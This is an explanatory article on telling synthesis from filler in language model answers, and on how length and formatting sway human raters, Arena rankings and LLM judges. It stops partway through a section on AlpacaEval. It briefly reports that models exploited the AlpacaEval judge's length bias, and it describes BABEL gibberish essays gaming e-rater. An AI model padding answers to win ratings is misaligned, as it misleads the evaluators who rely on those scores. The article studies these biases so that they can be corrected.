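# How to tell synthesis from filler in language model answers

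## What counts as synthesis and what counts as filler

*Synthesis* means stating a supported conclusion that follows from several pieces of evidence but that no single one of them states. *Filler* is text that an editor could remove without the reader learning any less about the question. Most language model answers contain some of each, along with a good deal that is neither, such as a plain report of a fact the reader asked for.

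The distinction matters most in long answers. A *deep research system* is a language model system that searches many documents and writes a long cited report. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) point out in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* that this takes more than summarising several documents, because the system has to weigh evidence, reconcile conflicting findings and decide what the evidence supports. They add that people increasingly read such reports instead of the underlying literature. Readers who have not opened the sources cannot easily tell whether a confident paragraph combines them or only rearranges them.

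The popular word for bad machine writing is "slop". *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how lay people understand the term, traces it to around 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime. On anonymous forums in the 2010s it meant lazy, look-alike films and other culture, and users applied it to AI images once text-to-image models appeared. In June 2025 Cambridge Dictionary added a sense for online content "of very low quality, especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". That definition covers false statements and ugly pictures as well as empty sentences. Filler is a narrower idea, and it doesn't depend on authorship, since people write it too. *SlopBench* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive AI writing, draws a similar distinction, noting that a response can be correct, safe and preferred and still sound mass-produced.

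### Claims and their sources

A *claim* is a single statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. A *restated claim* appears in a source, in the same or other words. A *derived claim* appears in no source but follows from the sources. An *unsupported claim* neither appears in the sources nor follows from them.

*AnalysisBank* (Yang, Ma et al., 2026), a study of automated financial reports, reproduces a good example of derivation by a human analyst. JPMorgan's investment banking fees had fallen 47 percent in a year, while Citi's revenues from the same business had fallen 64 percent. The analyst inferred that JPMorgan might have taken market share from its competitors. This inference requires both figures, neither of which is about market share.

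Yang and colleagues call such claims insights and distinguish them from standard expert analysis, such as splitting a fall in revenue into volume and price. The *insight rate* is the share of an answer's claims that are derived and go beyond what a careful reading of the sources yields. The sum of two figures from adjacent lines of a table is derived, but it does not count as an insight because any careful reader could work it out.

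*Smoothing* means drawing a stronger or broader conclusion than mixed or limited evidence allows. Singha Roy and colleagues set three conditions for it: the claim is a conclusion from aggregated evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part of the claim, and the evidence as a whole doesn't warrant the full claim. If the analyst had written that JPMorgan was pulling away from all its rivals, the sentence would have met all three conditions, because one competitor's figures for one quarter support only part of that claim. Partial support distinguishes smoothing from invention. It also makes smoothing hard to catch, since a reader who follows the citation will find some support for the claim.

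Restating sources can be useful. *Cancer Survivors’ Experience With Telehealth*, a systematic review, uses a procedure from Thomas and Harden that makes restatement a separate stage. The review codes the results of each study line by line, groups the codes into descriptive themes that stay close to the studies, and only then develops analytical themes that go beyond them. Without the descriptive material, a reader can't check the analytical themes. A restated claim can also be the entire answer, as when somebody asks what year a law took effect.

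### Four faults that look alike

People who complain about AI answers tend to confuse four problems: the answer is too long, it repeats itself, it is generic, or it restates its sources without adding any inference. Each problem can occur without the others, and an editor would handle each differently.

An answer is too long if it goes beyond the *minimal sufficient answer*, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and enough for the person asking. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote such an answer for each of 304 requests. They argue that without this baseline, a length count would mix necessary content with surplus. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" is enough. A reply that adds the city's population and founding date is too long, even though each detail is specific and none is repeated. Borisov and colleagues could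 set their baselines because they used only requests for which a short answer is clearly enough, and revised or removed items on which reviewers disagreed. Few policy or strategy questions would meet those criteria. Length alone also doesn't show that an answer contains filler, since a clause-by-clause comparison of forty contracts may run to thirty pages with nothing an editor could cut.

*Padding* is filler that only makes an answer longer, such as repetition, restating the question and stock caveats. Borisov and colleagues also mention openers like "Great question!". Padding is attractive to anyone training a model on people's ratings, since raters often prefer longer answers.

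Even a short answer can be repetitive. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) gave their annotators a three-sentence example: a project was a success, the team accomplished its goals successfully, and the successful outcome came from hard work. Another of their examples is generic without being repetitive. It answers a question about how to improve a marathon time by saying that running benefits the heart, mood and weight. The reply is true and only one sentence long, but it would fit many other questions about running equally well.

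A related fault shows up only when several answers are compared. A *template* is a fixed sequence of phrases, sentence forms or rhetorical moves that recurs in answers to different questions. An answer that follows a template may still contain many specific facts, so a template is a reason to read more closely but doesn't prove that the answer is filler.

Restating without inference is the easiest fault to miss, because each sentence is good on its own. Suppose a manager gives a model three reports and asks which of two suppliers to choose. The model replies with one accurate, concise paragraph per report but never chooses a supplier. Yang and colleagues blame this kind of result on the usual design of report-writing systems, in which developers prescribe the topics and sections but leave the reasoning within each section to the model's defaults. The model then describes trends and reports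 standard ratios whatever the data contain. Fixing such an answer requires going back to the evidence and doing the reasoning, because cutting text can't supply it.

### Why filler depends on the question and the reader

Whether a passage is filler depends partly on the reader, because the definition refers to what the reader learns. In *Relevance Theory*, the linguist Deirdre Wilson and the anthropologist Dan Sperber argue that new information is relevant to a person when it connects with what that person already has in mind and yields a worthwhile conclusion. The most important kind, they say, is a "contextual implication", which follows from the new information and the context together but from neither alone. For example, a traveller who sees the train arrive, looks at a watch and remembers the timetable can conclude that the train is late.

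This is close to synthesis, except that the traveller in the railway case supplies half the premises from memory, whereas in synthesis the writer of the answer combines the evidence and states the conclusion. So an answer that leaves an inference unstated may still serve a reader who knows the field, while a newcomer gets nothing from it.

On this theory, information is more relevant the more conclusions a person can draw from it, and less relevant the more effort it takes to draw them. Wilson and Sperber give the example of Mary, who dislikes most meat, is allergic to chicken and calls a dinner host to ask about the menu. The host could truthfully say that there will be meat, that there will be chicken, or that either there will be chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46. "Chicken" is more relevant than "meat" because Mary can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than the third reply, which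 is logically equivalent but makes her work out that 7² − 3 is 46 before she learns what is for dinner. The arithmetic is filler because it adds effort without adding any conclusions about dinner. "Chicken" might not matter much to a guest who eats everything.

Experiments on learning support this. In *The expertise reversal effect* (2011), researchers used animations to teach 104 students the basics of gradient descent, a method for finding a minimum. All the students had reported no experience of the subject, and the researchers made some of them relative "experts" by introducing them to it through the teaching material. Within each group, the researchers randomly chose who also got text explaining the animations. Novices with the extra text remembered the material better and applied it better to new problems than novices without it. Experts with the extra text did worse than experts without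 it. The researchers attributed this to mental load more than to motivation.

Other work supports this view. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites a series of studies in which readers who knew little about a text's subject understood it more deeply when it was elaborated, while knowledgeable readers did better with a sparer version. *Two types of redundancy in multimedia learning*, a literature review, reaches a similar conclusion about duplicated content, but based on only four studies. All of this research concerns teaching material, and someone who wants a quick answer from a chatbot may be less patient than a student. Still, a judge who calls an explanation filler should be able to say which reader didn't need it.

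### How professional editors mark "slop"

If filler depends on the reader, even skilled readers may disagree about it. Shaib and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how far they agree. They began with a written survey asking 19 people to define slop (the paper's abstract calls these interviews). Six respondents worked in natural language processing, five in writing, three in machine learning, two each in engineering and linguistics, and one in philosophy. Eight had never encountered the word in connection with AI. The researchers drew eleven codes from the replies, then merged them into seven. None of the codes records whether a text draws a conclusion from its evidence, so a tidy paraphrase of three sources could match none of them.

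Five professional copy-editors took part in a trial round, and three went on to the main task. The material was 150 news articles, some by people and some by language models, and 100 short passages in which models answered real search queries. Each editor read 71 articles and 41 passages, including 45 articles and 10 passages that all three read. Editors first decided whether the whole text was slop, then highlighted the words at fault and gave each highlight one or more codes.

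The editors agreed fairly well on which passages were problematic. In the news articles, 65 to 80 percent of one editor's highlights overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. They agreed little on whether an article was slop overall. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was −0.15, 0.06 and 0.29 for the three pairs on the news articles. Kappa tends to be lower when one label is uncommon, and the editors called only about a third of the articles slop. Gwet's AC1, which is less affected by this imbalance, was 0.12, 0.28 and 0.42.

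Agreement also varied a good deal from code to code. The last column below shows the kind of text in which Shaib and colleagues found that each code predicted the overall verdict. News is listed if the code was a significant predictor, and question answering if it was one of the strongest.

| Code | What the editor marks | Survey replies raising it | Agreement (AC1) | Predicts the verdict in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
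| Relevance | Text off the question or task | 9 | 0.22 | News |
| Density | Many words, little information | 5 | 0.45 | News |
| Factuality | Wrong or invented statements | 7 | 0.76 | Question answering |
| Bias | One-sidedness, or no point of view where the text needs one | 2 | 0.67 | News |
| Structure | Repetition; formula | 7; 2 | 0.51 | Question answering |
| Coherence | Disjointed or illogical flow | 6 | 0.39 | News |
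| Tone | Unnatural phrasing; wordiness; needless jargon; wrong register | 4; 5; 1; 3 | 0.20 | News |

The split between news and question answering makes sense, because the search answers averaged 55 words against 871 for the articles, which leaves little room for digression, and a person with a factual query cares first whether the answer is right. In the two sets combined, all seven codes predicted the verdict, relevance most strongly, followed by density and tone. The editors agreed least on relevance and tone, two of the strongest predictors, which probably accounts for some of their disagreement about verdicts. Personal standards account for more. On the news articles, one editor's verdicts were significantly associated with four of the codes, another's with density alone, and the third's with none. Because the editors gave their verdicts before highlighting the text, some of the highlights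 may be justifications after the fact.

Automatic measures reproduced the slop labels poorly. Shaib and colleagues fitted simple statistical models to counts of vocabulary and sentence structure, and to standard text-quality metrics. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a text labeled as slop above one that wasn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model used only sentence structure and scored 0.68.

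They also tried *model judges*, which are language models asked to score or compare answers. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini received the same guide as the editors. The models labeled between 3 and 8 percent of the texts slop, while the editors labeled 34 percent, and they caught at most 12 percent of the texts that the editors had labeled slop. When GPT-5 was asked to mark the offending words, its precision and recall were both below 0.2, even with five worked examples in the prompt.

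When GPT-5 worked through the codes one at a time, it flagged something in 80 percent of articles, and the editors did so in 82 percent. Its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.83, about the same as a judge would score by flagging four articles in five at random. Shaib and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign that the model largely agreed with the editors about which articles contained slop, but chance could explain them equally well. Newer models may well do better than these three, but no judge can agree closely with editors who disagree with one another.

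### An invented example

Because verdicts on whole texts are this unsteady, it is more practical to examine an answer sentence by sentence. The following example is invented and small enough to check by hand. A town councillor asks a language model whether the town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones this year. The model has three sources, which the councillor has not read.

- Source 1: an electric bus costs $300,000 more than a diesel bus.
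- Source 2: an electric bus saves $25,000 a year over a 12-year life.
- Source 3: a grant pays $150,000 per electric bus on orders placed by 30 June.

The sums ignore interest and inflation. The model's answer has ten sentences:

1. The question is whether the town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones this year.
2. Many factors matter in a decision of this kind.
3. Each electric bus costs $300,000 more to buy than a diesel one.
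4. Over its 12-year life, an electric bus saves the town $25,000 a year.
5. A grant of $150,000 per bus is available if the town places its order by 30 June.
6. It is important to remember that electric buses have a purchase price $300,000 higher than that of diesel buses.
7. With the grant, the town recovers the extra cost of each bus in six years.
8. Without the grant, recovery takes the whole life of the bus, so the purchase pays only if the town orders by 30 June.
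9. Residents will welcome the new buses.
10. In conclusion, the town should weigh its options carefully before it makes a decision.

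## How length and polish sway human raters

Checking an answer sentence by sentence is slow. A faster method, which both model developers and public leaderboards rely on, is to show people two answers and ask which is better. But people tend to choose the longer answer, and it is hard to tell how often they have a good reason, which makes their votes less useful for detecting filler.

### A test with practising lawyers

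In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried the shortcut on legal work, using 30 tasks from a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey built to resemble the work of large US law firms. Typical tasks are drafting questions for a first client interview and revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour. The judges were 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience.

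The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, so that they would know in advance which answer ought to win. The qualities were analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. A lawyer with more than 30 years in practice reviewed the method and thought the resulting variation was realistic for the work of junior lawyers.

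For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria that experts had written for that task) or compared the answers two at a time and picked the better one. The lawyers alternated between these methods from task to task, which produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

Comparisons matched the intended ranking of the three levels far better than rubric scores did. For each task, the researchers pooled the judgments, ranked the levels accordingly and correlated this ranking with the intended one. A rank correlation is 1 if two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. Comparisons were also quicker, with a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73. The rubrics did poorly partly because answers from different levels earned the same points on about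 three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion checks.

The figure of 0.908 comes from pooling the judgments of many lawyers, an average of 17 per task. In single comparisons, the lawyers picked the answer from the higher level 66.9 percent of the time, and that answer had the higher rubric score 54.2 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling makes the result much steadier. If 17 voters err independently and each is right 66.9 percent of the time, their majority is right about 93 percent of the time. But pooling also strengthens any leaning the voters share, so if each is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

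### Making the weaker answer longer

The lawyers may well have shared a bias toward longer answers, because the answer from the higher quality level was longer in 99.3 percent of the comparisons. An excellent answer was typically about twice as long as an intermediate answer to the same task.

The researchers therefore invited lawyers back to judge some of their earlier pairs again. They kept the excellent answer and had Claude write a new version of the other one. The old version had been shorter than the excellent answer, and the new version was longer by about the same number of words. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the old version 1,200, the new version would have about 2,800. Twelve lawyers made 300 of these judgments.

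The excellent answers' *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which people preferred them, fell from 70.3 percent to 43.7 percent. It fell more against intermediate answers (from 74.4 to 42.8 percent) than against good ones (from 64.2 to 45.0 percent). With only twelve lawyers, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the overall drop runs from 11.3 to 41.1 percentage points.

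A simple model divides the original advantage into two parts. Suppose that being longer adds L points to the excellent answer's win rate, that being shorter subtracts the same L points, and that everything else about the answer adds Q points in both cases. Then:

- before the reversal, 50 + Q + L = 70.3
- after the reversal, 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. In this model, about two thirds of the advantage is associated with length, and an excellent answer would beat a rival of equal length 57 percent of the time. This split is also very uncertain, since the interval for length's share runs from a little under half to more than nine tenths.

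Yang, Chen and colleagues warn that L does not measure bias alone, because the lengthened answers may contain more useful analysis and writing to a word target may change their quality in other ways. An "intermediate" answer of 2,800 words has room for points it would otherwise have left out. The size of the length gap also mattered less than a simple bias toward longer answers would suggest. In the original comparisons, the lawyers picked the better answer 64.0 percent of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7 percent of the time when it was largest.

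The pooled votes matched the intended order, but a ranking by word count would have matched it almost perfectly too, so we can't tell from the headline result of 0.908 how well lawyers recognise quality apart from length. The follow-up did not repeat the rubric scoring, so we don't know how far comparison would outperform it on answers of equal length. If 17 independent voters each chose the excellent answer 43.7 percent of the time, a majority of them would choose it about 30 percent of the time.

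### What people reward and what they say they want

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers a much broader audience than lawyers at large firms. It reanalyses PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023 from people living in 35 countries. Participants first rated how much various qualities of AI answers mattered to them. They then held several conversations, each starting with a prompt that up to four models answered, and scored every reply from 1 to 100. The reanalysis includes 29,347 replies and 1,396 people. It compares the scores that one person gave to different replies to the same prompt, so differences between prompts or between strict and generous raters can't explain the results.

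Of the twelve textual features in the analysis, length had the largest effect on scores. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, holding constant the other features, the model and the reply's position on the screen. The corresponding increases were 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and 1.58 for coherence. In later turns, when people compared two replies from the same model, length added only 1.84 points.

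Participants also rated how factual and informative their chosen reply was, and they gave higher ratings the longer it was compared with the alternatives. This association was modest (0.09 standard deviations), but the association with information density was almost zero (0.01). The researchers measured density by counting numbers and capitalised words, such as names, per hundred words, which is only a rough guide to how much a reply says. Still, these figures suggest that padding, which makes a reply longer and less dense, would barely lower its ratings and might raise them.

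People's stated priorities were a poor guide to how they treated length. The survey never asked about length, and how people ranked the other qualities had no detectable link to the weight they gave length. Their absolute ratings of those qualities had some link, mainly because people who cared more about replies reflecting their values rewarded length less, which the researchers had not expected. However, people who ranked a quality highly tended to favour models that other participants saw as strong on that quality.

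Participants' specific requests revealed more about how they weighed length. In written comments after their conversations, 7 percent asked at least once for shorter replies and 24 percent asked for longer ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the search rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. People who asked for shorter replies in their other conversations gave length less weight, and those who asked for longer replies gave it more. This held even when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Their estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter replies in all their other conversations would give length roughly zero weight.

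When people explained a particular choice, their reasons matched their impressions of the reply far more closely than they matched its measurable features. Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be sincere and still be responding to its length.

### Ease of reading as a cue to quality

Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain such results with the lens model, a psychological account of judgment. A reader can't observe a quality like accuracy directly and has to infer it from visible cues. Length is a reasonable cue for a reader who can't check the content, since a writer who knows more usually has more to say.

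Ease of reading, which psychologists call *processing fluency*, is another cue. The study cites a 2009 article by Adam Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer for the finding that it affects how good a message seems, whatever its substance. Readers mistake some of that ease for quality in the content. Confidence may have a similar effect, since other work cited in the study found that people judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are.

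Filler benefits from this because it is easy to read. In the bus example, readers can follow the advice in sentence 10, that the town should weigh its options carefully, without slowing down. Sentence 8 contains the conclusion the councillor needs, but readers must do some quick arithmetic to see why recovery without the grant takes twelve years. Wilson and Sperber weigh a reader's effort against the conclusions it yields, but a rater who skims two answers may notice only the effort.

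### How Chatbot Arena adjusts for style

Leaderboards built on votes have to deal with this problem at scale. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets visitors put a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It ranks the models with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each language model A gets a strength, β_A, and the difference between two strengths predicts who wins:

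log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out how the site's operators added style to this equation. For length, the extra term is:

γ × (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

The count is in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes. Dividing by the total expresses the difference as a share of the two answers' combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore differ by 2 percent, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 33 percent, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Headers, bold text and lists get terms of the same form. The operators estimate all the strengths and style coefficients together from the votes, so that γ captures the general advantage of longer answers and each β reflects how a model would do if style were equal.

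*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. The table shows the coefficients from both analyses.

| Feature | Formatting only (2024) | Length and formatting (2024) | Emoji and tone added (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
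| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |
| Very positive tone | – | – | 0.0285 |
| Neutral tone | – | – | −0.0258 |
| Negative tone | – | – | −0.0428 |
| Emoji | – | – | −0.0039 |

Length matters most in both years. If the units are standard deviations, as is usual for normalised features, its coefficient of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56 percent of the time instead of 50. Adding length to the equation cuts the coefficient for lists from 0.111 to 0.031, which means that much of the apparent preference for lists goes with a preference for longer answers. Tone matters less than length in the equation, but very positive answers still beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. A warm tone can come from stock phrases as easily as from attention to the question.

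A six-percentage-point difference can move a model many places on a crowded leaderboard. When LMSYS controlled for length and formatting in 2024, GPT-4o-mini dropped from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Arena still adjusts for style, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without the adjustment. Its *FAQ* mentions style control as a reason for choosing the Bradley-Terry model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the search leaderboard went back to the ordinary model by default in August 2025 because style affects votes differently there, which implies that the adjusted ranking is the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two more biases it had found in votes from one-to-one chats. People favoured the answer on the left, and models did better when the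 earlier turns of the conversation came from the same company. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), which describes a rival leaderboard, lists response length, formatting and loading time among the factors it controls for.

Anyone with a set of votes can try this, since LMArena, as the company was then called, released the code. But LMSYS acknowledged from the start that the method is limited because the votes are observational and length may correlate with quality. Working through a reasoning problem step by step, for instance, makes an answer longer and may also make it better. The equation can't separate that kind of length from padding, so it may take away credit for both. It also adjusts model rankings over many votes, so it can't show whether one answer won because of its filler.

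### When clinicians choose

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested whether experts look past style when the stakes are high, using 26,804 blind comparisons by more than 736 clinicians. The clinicians also scored the answers for harmlessness and accuracy from −2 to +2, with negative scores marking a clinically meaningful failure.

Clinicians preferred GPT-OSS 120B most, but it failed on harmlessness in 18.0 percent of ratings, the highest rate of the twelve models in the results table. Llama 3.3 70B was second from bottom in preference and failed in 6.8 percent. Those two are extreme cases, and the second and third most preferred models had low failure rates. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is close to zero. The mix of cases also differed between models, and some cases included electrocardiogram images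 that were very hard for the models, so the failure rates do not rank the models fairly by safety.

In a second analysis, the researchers tried to predict the vote in each comparison from three groups of features, one group at a time. Length, together with the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness, predicted votes slightly better than the clinicians' scores for harmlessness and accuracy did. Whether an answer refused or escalated the case predicted almost nothing.

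Elhassan and colleagues call the third group "surface" features, which slightly understates their importance, because an answer that leaves out a necessary test is incomplete in a way that matters to the patient. The result shows that a clinician's vote is a weak guide to safety, but it doesn't show that length by itself outweighed safety.

### The case for the raters

Other evidence also favours the raters. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* could have matched the intended order 99.3 percent of the time by always choosing the longer answer. They matched it 66.9 percent of the time, so they must have rejected the longer answer in about a third of the comparisons. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that quality in legal work often depends on edge cases and attention to detail, which take up space. They had also asked for completeness and depth in the excellent answers, so those answers would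 be expected to be longer.

The PRISM replies had a median length of 57 words. At that length an extra sentence is quite likely to add something, and more participants asked for longer replies than for shorter ones. Preferences for length also varied a good deal between people. Chen, Zheng and Zhu fitted a statistical model in which the average weight on length was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven marks replies down for being longer. An average preference for length therefore depends partly on who did the rating.

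The disagreement is about what the extra words contained, and it cannot be resolved with any of these datasets because length and content varied together. Preferring a longer answer is hard to defend when a short one is clearly enough, as with Borisov and colleagues' requests, but it may be good judgment for a legal memo or a treatment plan.

### Getting more out of human ratings

Someone who wants to use human ratings can first test whether the raters prefer answers with added filler. In the bus example, one version could contain only sentences 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8, which include everything the sources support. A second version could add sentences 1, 2, 6 and 10, which restate the question, repeat the price and give stock advice. The councillor would learn nothing more from the second version, so raters who prefer it are responding to length or polish. This is a cleaner test than generating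 a separate, longer answer, because the useful content stays the same.

When comparing real answers, it helps to pair ones of similar length. Choosing pairs from existing answers is safer than asking a model to hit a word count, which may change the content. Matching lengths makes less sense when a brief reply would do, because it removes a difference in length that raters should notice.

If the better-looking answers are nearly always longer, a subsample in which they are shorter will show how much the result depends on length. The subsample needs enough raters. In *JudgmentBench*, twelve lawyers made 300 judgments, and the interval was still 30 points wide. Because raters differ from one another, recruiting more of them would probably help more than asking the same twelve for more judgments.

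Raters should also support their reasons with specific passages. General reasons such as "more informative" mostly repeat an impression, as the PRISM results suggest, and the copy-editors in Shaib and colleagues' study agreed more about faulty passages than about whole articles. A rater who prefers the padded bus answer would have to point to a sentence that taught them something, and every such sentence is also in the short version. Raters should identify the passage before they vote, so that they don't pick one afterwards to justify their vote.

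Expert raters are necessary when only a specialist can tell whether the content is right. But the lawyers and clinicians show that experts can still be swayed by length and presentation, so they are most useful when they answer specific questions as well as voting. Elhassan and colleagues used such answers to correct their ranking, reversing a clinician's vote if the clinician had given the other answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. This rule is blunt because a one-point difference on either scale overrides everything else the clinician saw in the answer. A gentler approach would be to have the same expert review those comparisons again.

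## How length sways model judges, and how to correct for it

Human ratings are slow and costly, so developers often have a language model compare answers instead. Testing companies automated essay marking much earlier for similar reasons, and length proved to be one of the easiest ways to fool their software.

### High marks for nonsense essays

Ellis Page, who developed the first essay-scoring software in the 1960s, distinguished the quality a marker cares about from a measurable proxy for it. For example, a computer couldn't judge a student's choice of words, but it could count the words that weren't on a list of common ones. Perelman (2020) argues in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that later software still worked this way. E-rater, the scoring engine of the testing company ETS, measured an essay's development and organisation by the number of its discourse elements (roughly, paragraphs)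 and their average length. ETS added up many such proxies, weighting them to match human readers' marks as closely as possible. A proxy can accompany quality in ordinary essays but still be easy to produce without it. Perelman compares this to a large home library, whose owner is probably well read, although decorators also buy books by the foot.

In 2014 Perelman and three undergraduates wrote BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into a meaningless essay full of long, rare words. A typical sentence is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. He brought many of them close to the site's 1,000-word limit by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords. On a scale from 1 to 6, every essay scored at least 4 and 16 scored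 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words. Several early scoring programs gave the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

ETS's own researchers repeated the test on a larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version, with a new measure of coherence, gave many of them lower scores, but these were still far too high. The researchers then trained a separate detector, which made no mistakes on a test set of 41,260 real and BABEL essays. It flagged fewer than 100 of some 435,000 essays from real exams.

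Cahill and colleagues point out that students are unlikely to write such gibberish in an exam, and that in high-stakes tests ETS sends an essay to more human markers if the software and the first marker disagree widely. Perelman agrees about the students and concludes that the detector solves the wrong problem. A nonsense detector won't catch students who memorise rare words and inflate their essays without writing nonsense. It would also miss padding in a language model's answer, since each sentence makes sense.

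### Length and formatting bias in model judges

Language models respond to much more of a text's meaning than e-rater did. In 2023 researchers released MT-Bench, a set of test questions with human votes on the answers, and reported that GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences more than 80 percent of the time. Leaderboards such as AlpacaEval then adopted GPT-4 as a judge. But Borisov and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 and 2024 in which GPT-4 tended to favour the longer of two answers of similar quality, and one in which it did so even when the longer answer was wrong. AlpacaEval's creators at first did not correct for length because people showed a similar bias. Once the leaderboard became popular, models exploited the judge's bias in ways that would probably not have worked on people. The creators added a correction in 2024.

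In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared five judges and nine ways of prompting them, including a plain baseline. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, so they don't cover the newest models. To measure length bias, Soumik had a model expand 50 short answers to nearly three times their length on average by elaborating without adding facts. To measure formatting bias, Soumik presented the same content both as plain prose and in Markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. A fair judge would call every pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it picks the other, so it runs from −1 to 1.

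In the "combined" method, the most elaborate in the table below, the judge scores both answers on five criteria and reasons step by step before choosing one. The judge does this twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ. The last two columns show how often each judge matched the human verdict on 400 MT-Bench comparisons.

| Judge | Formatting bias | Length bias | Length bias, combined method | Agreement with people | Agreement, combined method |
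|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 0.14 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.28 | 65.0% | 65.7% |

With the plain prompt, formatting bias was larger than length bias for every judge except Llama. Three judges favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral and Claude leaned towards shorter ones. Claude's preference amounts to a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so it may be due to chance.

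Some of the preference for formatting may be reasonable, since it was strongest for mathematics and factual questions, where lists and headings can help, and weakest for creative writing. To check, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57 percent of the time, while four of the five model judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about what people prefer, because the two annotators agreed on only 53 percent of the pairs.

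The judges that favoured padded answers could still detect missing content. When Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length, every judge preferred the complete version at least 88 percent of the time with the plain prompt.

Only a few of the corrections had a statistically reliable effect on agreement with people. Soumik ran 20 comparisons between a corrected judge and its baseline, and adjusted for the chance that some would look significant by luck. In a regression that allowed for differences between questions, three improvements were still significant after this adjustment: the combined method for Claude and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and step-by-step reasoning alone for Claude, which raised agreement from 58.0 to 65.2 percent. Only the two combined-method improvements were still significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the questions where one method was right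 and the other was wrong.

None of this removed length bias. Under the combined method, four of the five judges favoured longer answers more strongly than before, and Claude went from slightly preferring short answers to slightly preferring long ones. A judge's agreement with people and its length bias can rise together, perhaps because the human voters also favour longer answers. Agreement with human votes is therefore poor evidence that a judge ignores padding.

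Other recent measurements differ widely. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found little length bias in the 21 judges it covers, with none above 0.011 on MT-Bench, although it warns against extending this result to other tasks or instructions. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle images as well as text, and found that extra words with no extra meaning swayed them more than the order of the answers did.

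In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and four judges compare the summaries. The judges picked the longer summary in 74 percent of decided pairs, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then had the models revise each summary until its word count was within 10 percent of a target. After that, the longer summary won 57 percent of the time. Revision can also change content, so the drop may not be due to length alone.

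### How AlpacaEval controls for length

Revising every answer to a set length takes a lot of work, and a leaderboard that receives finished answers can't do it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects the scores afterwards. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

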